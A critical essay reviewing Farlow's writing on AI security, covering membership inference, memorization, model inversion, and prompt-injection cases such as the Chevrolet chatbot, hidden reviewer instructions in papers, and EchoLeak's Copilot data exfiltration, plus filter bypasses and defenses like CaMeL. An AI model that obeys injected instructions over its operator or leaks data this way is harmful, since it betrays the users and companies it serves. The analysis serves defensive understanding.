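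A low loss can also mean that a record is easy to predict. Better attacks allow for this by training "shadow models" on similar data, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the target's answer resembles more. But these attacks don't work very well on large language models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues trained many such shadow models. In practical settings, the attack gave a training text a higher membership score than an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

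The Stanford lecture describes a test for text that a model has memorized. Researchers give a language model the start of a passage and calculate the probability that it produces the rest word for word, which is the product of the probabilities of each token. For a 50-token continuation, an average probability of 0.9 per token gives 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, while 0.99 gives about 60%. So a high result is hard to explain unless the model has seen the passage. In a 2025 paper that the lecture quotes, Cooper and colleagues found that for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly. A private record that appears once is much less likely to be reproduced than that book, which is all over the internet.

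Model inversion starts without a record. The attacker picks an answer, such as the name of one person in a face recognition system, and searches for the input that makes the model most confident of it:

x* = argmaxₓ f_θ(x)_name

The computer follows the gradient, as in an evasion attack, but starts from a blank image and keeps going until a face appears. The result is usually a blurry composite, not an actual training photograph. But if all the training photographs under that name show the same person, the composite may be enough to recognize him.

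Farlow's example of a privacy failure is weaker than any of these. She writes that in April 2023 a researcher sent ChatGPT empty prompts, got unsolicited answers and suspected a leak of other users' data. Her wording is careful ("suspected", "initially"), but she includes the case in a list of AI weaknesses exploited in the real world. A language model produces likely text whatever the input, so with an empty prompt it may well generate both a question and an answer. A real leak also needn't involve the model. A month earlier, a bug in a software library had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations.

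### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Farlow writes that in December 2023 an attack exploited a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot "to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for only $1", but no car was sold. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot on a California dealer's website to agree with anything the customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then asked for a Tahoe for $1, and the chatbot agreed. This was a prompt injection because the chatbot followed a stranger's instructions instead of its operator's. The dealership suffered some embarrassment and took the chatbot down.

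Bakke typed his instructions himself, but in an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in something that the model will read for somebody else. Farlow and her co-host discussed cases of this in *Creative prompt injection in the wild*, a 2025 episode of The AI Security Podcast. The episode notes link to news coverage of academics who had hidden instructions in their papers, often in white text, telling any AI reviewer to be positive. *Nikkei* had found 17 such papers from 14 institutions, but it is unknown how many of them got a better review this way.

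Another paper in the notes, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, contains a visible instruction for language models to read only a certain table. Its lead author said she had put traps in the paper for people who used AI to summarize it. She used the same technique, but it is hard to call her an attacker.

The episode notes also link to EchoLeak, a much more serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it. When she later asks Copilot a related question, it retrieves the email along with the company's documents, follows the instructions and puts confidential text into the web address of an image. Her computer then requests the image, which sends the text to the attacker's server. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw, and Microsoft had patched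 it by June 23, 2025, when Farlow and her co-host covered it in an earlier episode of The AI Security Podcast, *Threat intel digest* (2025).

Farlow uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly than this. Her example in the No Starch Press chapter is people bypassing a language model's guardrails to get output that its developer tried to prevent. Many specialists would call that a jailbreak, and the Stanford lecture treats jailbreaks and prompt injection separately. One could defend her usage by calling injection the technique and a bypassed guardrail the result, but the distinction is worth keeping because the defenses differ. A developer can train a model to refuse to give instructions for making a weapon, but not to refuse to summarize an email or load an image, the harmless actions that EchoLeak combined. The user's role also differs, since the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but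 usually the one who loses data in an indirect injection.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Farlow compares these threats with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. She writes that it topped the first list of web security risks from OWASP, a security nonprofit, in 2003, and is still among the most serious two decades later. She concludes that today's critical AI threats will probably last as well. In fact, unvalidated parameters topped the 2003 list, command injection was sixth, and injection didn't reach the top until 2010. But SQL injection has lasted, and the same podcast episode that covered the patched Copilot flaw discussed an ordinary case of it in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting language models to data.

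Others also compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge, who tests companies' defenses by attacking them, compares the present to the early web, when SQL injection was everywhere. Snyk's *Securing the Future of AI with Dr. Peter Garraghan* also calls the two attacks similar, but Garraghan adds that an attacker can talk an AI into revealing information, as they might with a person.

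The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the comparison is dangerous. It argued in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that people who believe in it will expect the same kind of fix. Consider a website that looks up customers with this command:

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '[what the visitor typed]'

A visitor who types x' OR '1'='1 turns the condition into "the name is x, or 1 equals 1". That is true of every customer, so the database returns them all. A parameterized query prevents this. The programmer first sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, then sends the text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command.

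A language model has no such gap, because the operator's instructions, the user's question and the attacker's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts what comes next. Marking the email as "data" only adds tokens, which the model may or may not follow. The agency concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind, and Corbridge notes that the leading AI labs describe it as effectively unsolvable.

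This seems right, and it strengthens Farlow's prediction while undermining her reason for it. SQL injection has lasted because programmers keep failing to use a known remedy, whereas prompt injection is likely to last because it has no known remedy. The difference matters to her audience of security professionals, who may otherwise look for an equivalent of the parameterized query and trust any product a vendor sells as one.

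Filters are a common substitute. For example, a second language model can check incoming text for injections, but the Stanford lecture shows that the text can also include an instruction for that model to answer "No". In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

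The agency advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage they can do. The Chevrolet chatbot happened to meet this standard, because it could promise a car but had no power to sell one. CaMeL, a more ambitious design in the Stanford lecture, restores some of the separation that databases have. One model turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software then runs the program and enforces rules, such as never emailing a file to somebody outside the company. In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. An attacker's email could still make the summary of that email false, but it couldn't add a step to the program.

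## Her argument that organizations underrate these attacks

A company can accept that all five kinds of attack work and still have better things to spend its security budget on. Farlow thinks most companies get this wrong, usually because nobody asks the question. In the conclusion of *Practical AI Security*, Farlow calls herself an AI optimist but worries about "glaring security gaps" that nobody is closing fast enough. Her argument has shifted in places since 2023, but it runs roughly like this:

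1. Organizations are adopting AI much faster than they are learning that people can attack it.
2. AI models have weaknesses that ordinary security controls miss.
3. Industry secured early computers and networks too late, and is still dealing with the results.
4. So organizations and governments should secure AI now.

The conclusion also depends on how likely attacks are, since a weakness that nobody exploits does little harm. Farlow has tried to measure that likelihood too.

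### Adoption and awareness

In their 2023 submission, Farlow and Banfield told the Australian government that over 90% of surveyed business leaders used some kind of AI, and that only a fraction of those businesses considered AI security or knew about it. They cite *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2020 study by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, for both claims. The study supports the claim about awareness but not the one about adoption.

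Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, studied 28 organizations, mostly based in the US or Europe. At each, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They picked only organizations with fairly mature machine learning, so their sample can't be used to estimate what share of businesses use AI. The 90% figure is not in their paper.

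Of the 25 surveyed organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction says 25 out of 28, apparently because it includes three government bodies that gave no usable answer.) Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already safe against these attacks.

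The sample is small, contains no start-ups and predates ChatGPT. But 22 of the organizations were in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare, including ten in cybersecurity. If these organizations weren't ready in 2020, the average retailer probably wasn't either. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarizes work by Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 people and also found low awareness, because practitioners put functionality first.

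The glasses and stickers in Farlow's demonstrations illustrate evasion in the physical world, but no organization chose that attack when Kumar and colleagues asked which would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model theft. The researchers suggest that nobody chose physical evasion because the organizations had no cars or drones.

A later version of Farlow's statistic is more precise but still has no source. MINT Lab's *AI Security Likelihood Analysis*, a web page about a research project she led, repeats the 90% and adds that only 14% of those companies are aware of AI security or practice it. The 14% doesn't match Kumar and colleagues' findings either. Three of their 25 organizations (12%) secured their models, and five of 28 (18%) had working knowledge.

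Newer surveys suggest that awareness has improved a lot. The World Economic Forum found that 64% of organizations had a process for assessing the security of their AI tools in 2026, up from 37% in 2025, and that 40% reviewed the tools periodically. According to AB magazine, the 2026 survey covered 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries. These respondents think about security more than most people do, and an assessment might consist only of a questionnaire sent to the tool's vendor.

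Security vendors' surveys are more mixed. Black Hat MEA's *AI is the new insider* reports a Thales survey in which 30% of organizations had a dedicated AI security budget, up from 20%. TechRepublic's *15 AI Security Lessons From Black Hat and Ai4 2026* (2026) covers a Kiteworks survey that placed only 7% of organizations in its top security tier and found that 79% had no kill switch. TechRepublic concludes that this gap has widened, but it compares the 79% with Kiteworks' forecast of about 60%, not with an earlier measurement.

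More people have now heard of AI security, and Farlow doesn't really claim otherwise. She told Pandagle in March 2026 that the market had taken about three years to become ready. She said the most common gap in large companies is now AI literacy, with leaders and staff deploying AI without understanding how it behaves or where it fails. On the Palo Alto Networks podcast, she described executives who assume that the IT team is handling AI security, while the AI team and the security team each leave it to the other. She also told UNSW BusinessThink that potential clients have said Microsoft takes care of AI security for them because they use its products.

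These are a consultant's anecdotes, but Kumar and colleagues heard much the same thing. One of their respondents rented machine learning as a service and expected the provider to make it robust. The recent surveys don't show whether organizations underrate these attacks, because they count budgets and procedures, and a company can have both without understanding the attacks well.

### What ordinary controls miss

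In the No Starch Press chapter, Farlow argues that AI needs more than ordinary security, mainly because models are hard to interpret, hard to patch, variable in their outputs and very large.

She illustrates the first with a small model from her book that recommends wine. One of its layers alone has 64 × 32 = 2,048 weights, and nobody could tell from reading them why the model suggested a red, so nobody could spot tampering that way either. An ordinary control does help, because a company can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished file and check later whether the file has changed, without understanding the weights. That won't reveal poisoning, which happens before the file is finished.

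Her best point is probably about patching. A software vendor can correct a faulty line of code and send the fix to every customer. A model that misreads patterned glasses has no faulty line, so the developer may have to retrain it or put defenses around it. Those defenses can be quite effective. Microsoft, for example, fixed EchoLeak without needing a language model that ignores malicious emails.

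Her explanation of variable outputs is partly wrong. She attributes them to randomness in training, but that explains only why two training runs produce different models. A finished image classifier gives practically the same answer to the same picture every time. Chatbots' answers vary mainly because the software picks each token partly at random. Her practical point still holds for chatbots, since one failed attack proves little. If an injection works 5% of the time, an attacker who tries it 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

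Size makes all of this worse, but large conventional systems are hard to secure too.

Kumar and colleagues supply better evidence than Farlow does for the comparison with early computing. In 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a single-line error in Microsoft's web server software. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, which led to a standard process for writing secure code. Reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 versions of Microsoft's database server.

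This supports Farlow's view that a systematic effort works and is better started early. But Microsoft's engineers knew how to fix the bugs once they looked for them. Prompt injection has no such fix, so for a company with a chatbot, acting early mostly means restricting what it can do.

The weakest part of the 2023 submission is its warning about finance. Farlow and Banfield write that attacks on image models are "proven to work" in fields such as banking, where fake transactions could crash the stock market. They cite two papers, but neither tests a financial system. One is the stop-sign experiment by Eykholt and colleagues. In the other, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated seven of nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year.

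The mathematics of evasion also applies outside images, so a fraud detector could well have the same kind of weakness. But a payment gives a thief fewer features to alter than an image with 10,000 pixels, and he can't change some of them, such as the amount or the recipient, without giving up what he wanted. Even if he succeeds, getting a payment past a fraud detector is a much smaller thing than crashing a stock market.

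### How often attacks happen

Security staff usually estimate a risk by multiplying how bad an event would be by how likely it is. Farlow thought researchers had neglected the likelihood of attacks on AI, so she and Tania Sadhani, her podcast co-host, set out to estimate it. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds technology research, gave them $50,000. Their advisers were Seth Lazar, who leads the MINT Lab at the Australian National University, and Tim Lynar of UNSW Canberra.

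The pair spent a year searching databases of AI incidents and found 91 recorded security incidents. They added information to each and applied several statistical models. According to MINT Lab's *MINT Seminar Dec 5*, the modelling was Bayesian, which means it starts with a range of plausible rates and revises it as data comes in. They released an interim report and part of the data, and asked listeners for more data in *The AI Security Likelihood Project*, an episode of their podcast. In 2025 they announced the final report in another episode, *How Likely Are AI Security Incidents?*, and that December Farlow presented the findings at Black Hat MEA, a security conference in Saudi Arabia.

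Neither her conference abstract nor the episode notes give a probability, and it's hard to know what to make of 91 incidents without one. A rough formula shows the difficulty:

recorded incidents ≈ N × T × λ × r

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100,000 organizations have AI worth attacking and that databases recorded 91 attacks on them over five years. If every attack gets recorded, that's about one attack a year for every 5,500 organizations. If only one attack in 100 gets recorded, it's about one for every 55. Bayesian modelling doesn't get around this, because the count gives information only about the attack rate multiplied by the share of attacks recorded. The answer depends largely on what the modeller assumes about that share. Sadhani was still asking in the title of a 2026 talk, listed on Meetup, whether open data can improve such estimates.

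There are good reasons to think r is low. The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary submissions, so MIT researchers who use it warn of sampling bias. *Mind the Gap* (2024) points out that most schemes for reporting AI incidents don't focus on security, and that the European AI Act defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause, not by whether an attacker caused them.

Farlow's book is more cautious than her talks. In the No Starch Press chapter, she concedes that there is "limited public evidence" of attackers exploiting the known flaws in AI products, and adds that it's hard to tell whether attackers aren't trying or defenders can't detect them. She also notes that no rule specifically requires companies to report AI attacks. These points are reasonable, but the public record would look much the same if attacks were rare. She told UNSW BusinessThink that when she founded Mileva,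 the only evidence for her warnings was classified, which may be true but gives people without a clearance no way to evaluate it.

Counts of vulnerabilities don't measure how often attacks happen, because they record flaws that somebody found. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro report 2,130 AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, up 34.6% in a year. Researchers disclosed many thousands of vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2022, and Farlow cites a count by the security company Rapid7 that attackers had exploited at least 186 of them by January 2024.

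The nature of the 91 incidents also matters. Farlow's abstract gives two examples of attackers using adversarial machine learning: evading malware classifiers "with poisoned data" and hiding malicious code in open-source models. The first closely resembles her mistaken account of the Cylance attack. The second is ordinary malware in a new kind of file. If many of the 91 are like the second example, they show that AI products need conventional security, which is already widely accepted.

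Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry, pose a more direct challenge, summed up as "real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that watches networks for intruders. Outsiders can't see such a model's parameters or freely query it, and the features of network traffic depend on each other too much to change at will, so simple blind changes are more practical.

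Attackers may not need gradients, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best. With the invented face matcher with 10,000 pixels, an attacker who can see the score changes each pixel in turn by 0.01, keeps the change if the score falls and reverses it if not. After about 10,000 queries, he has the same altered picture that the gradient would have given him, although that many queries from one source may attract attention.

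Farlow's own cases mostly fit Apruzzese's view. The California fraudster wore a wig, and Chris Bakke just asked a chatbot for a cheap car. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) likewise mentions 15 interviews with practitioners that turned up only "rudimentary" attacks on AI.

She could reply that if crude attacks work, organizations have even more reason to worry. She told Palo Alto Networks that her casino talk was meant to show how vulnerable most models still are to basic attacks. But by "basic" she meant attacks that rely on optimization, the kind Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't find in the wild. The crude attacks support her conclusion that companies should act, but suggest they should start with forged licenses and chatbots that have too much power. And some attackers will ignore the model. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that his organization's top threat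 was targeted phishing and malware, and that adversarial machine learning looked "futuristic".

### AI security and cybersecurity

Who should deal with these attacks depends partly on how AI security relates to cybersecurity, and Farlow has described this relationship in several ways. In 2023 she and Banfield called AI security an extension of cybersecurity. In 2024 she told Palo Alto Networks that the two were different, and told Croft that without action AI security would supersede cybersecurity as one of the world's greatest threats. In her 2025 Black Hat abstract, she offered the "hot take" that cybersecurity will soon be a subset of AI security. The 2026 book describes them as overlapping fields, like the circles of a Venn diagram.

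Some of these differences aren't contradictions, because the book describes current technology and the talk predicts the future. Farlow may also have written the chapter before she gave the talk, so the order of publication doesn't prove that she retreated from the talk's claims.

Still, the prediction is hard to believe if "subset" has its normal meaning, because every cybersecurity problem, including a stolen laptop or a reused password, would have to be an AI security problem. That wouldn't be true even if every computer had AI in it, since a thief with the password still wouldn't need to attack the AI. A study of 91 incidents could hardly establish the prediction. Farlow's own review of the threats in the book is evidence against it, since she finds that AI products often have conventional software flaws, while most AI-specific flaws are still at the research or testing stage. The Venn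 diagram fits that evidence much better, and it also fits her original recommendation that Australia's existing cybersecurity authority take on AI.

### Her remedies

That recommendation was part of a plan for government, which Farlow and Banfield asked to fund research and encourage bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and red teams, which attack a system to test it. They also wanted standards and legislation, arguing that less wealthy organizations would not have kept writing secure code without regulation. Large AI companies had their own red teams, but without a regulated mandate these might exist mainly to reassure the public.

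Farlow recommends that companies start with education. She told Pandagle that executives should work through realistic attack scenarios to sharpen their judgment, not to become engineers. She also recommends introducing controls in stages, because not every organization needs an elaborate system at the start. In UNSW BusinessThink, she advises companies to tell employees what they may put into ChatGPT and why, assess the risk of every tool (including AI features that vendors switch on by default), document where data goes, and name someone responsible.

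How much of this is worth paying for depends on the probability of an attack, which is unknown. Suppose an attack would cost a company $1 million. If one in 5,500 organizations is attacked each year, the company's expected loss is about $180 a year, less than the cost of a morning's training. If one in 55 is attacked, it's about $18,000. Naming somebody responsible costs little enough to make sense at either rate. Farlow and Banfield also wanted the cybersecurity authority to manage reporting obligations. This might be their most useful proposal, because the reports would show which rate is closer to the truth.

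Farlow has a commercial interest in this argument, since her company, Mileva, sells the training she recommends. On the Palo Alto Networks podcast she criticized companies that treat AI security as a technical problem and build testing tools for it, whereas she finds that it is just as much a problem of people and process. Both she and those companies sell solutions to the problem as they describe it. However, she told Pandagle that she had avoided venture capital so that nobody would push her to put short-term profit first, and told Croft that she would do the work for free if she didn't have the company. These statements are good evidence that she is sincere, but they don't show that she is right. Kumar and colleagues' interviews are more helpful for judging that, although their employer also sells AI and security products.

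Joe Lopes, a security practitioner who reviewed Farlow's book in July 2026, praised the first three chapters, called the threat-modelling section a masterclass and thought the 3 D's worth borrowing. But he found the security chapters shallow, because Farlow also had to explain basic security to machine learning engineers. His larger complaint was that she focuses on companies that train their own models and leaves out most of what a company renting one needs to know, such as how to connect a chatbot safely, log and block malicious inputs, or put a firewall in front of the model.

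The free chapter supports his point. Even in the diagram where users reach the model only through a browser, the model sits in a zone that the company controls. Farlow notes that a start-up building on GPT would face different threats, but she doesn't draw that start-up's system. She offers retraining as one answer to weaknesses that nobody can patch, but it is little use to a company that rents its model, because the provider owns the parameters. Ten of the 28 organizations in Kumar and colleagues' study already relied on rented machine learning in 2020, and the share is surely higher now. The advice Farlow gave UNSW BusinessThink is more useful to such organizations than much of what Lopes found in the book.
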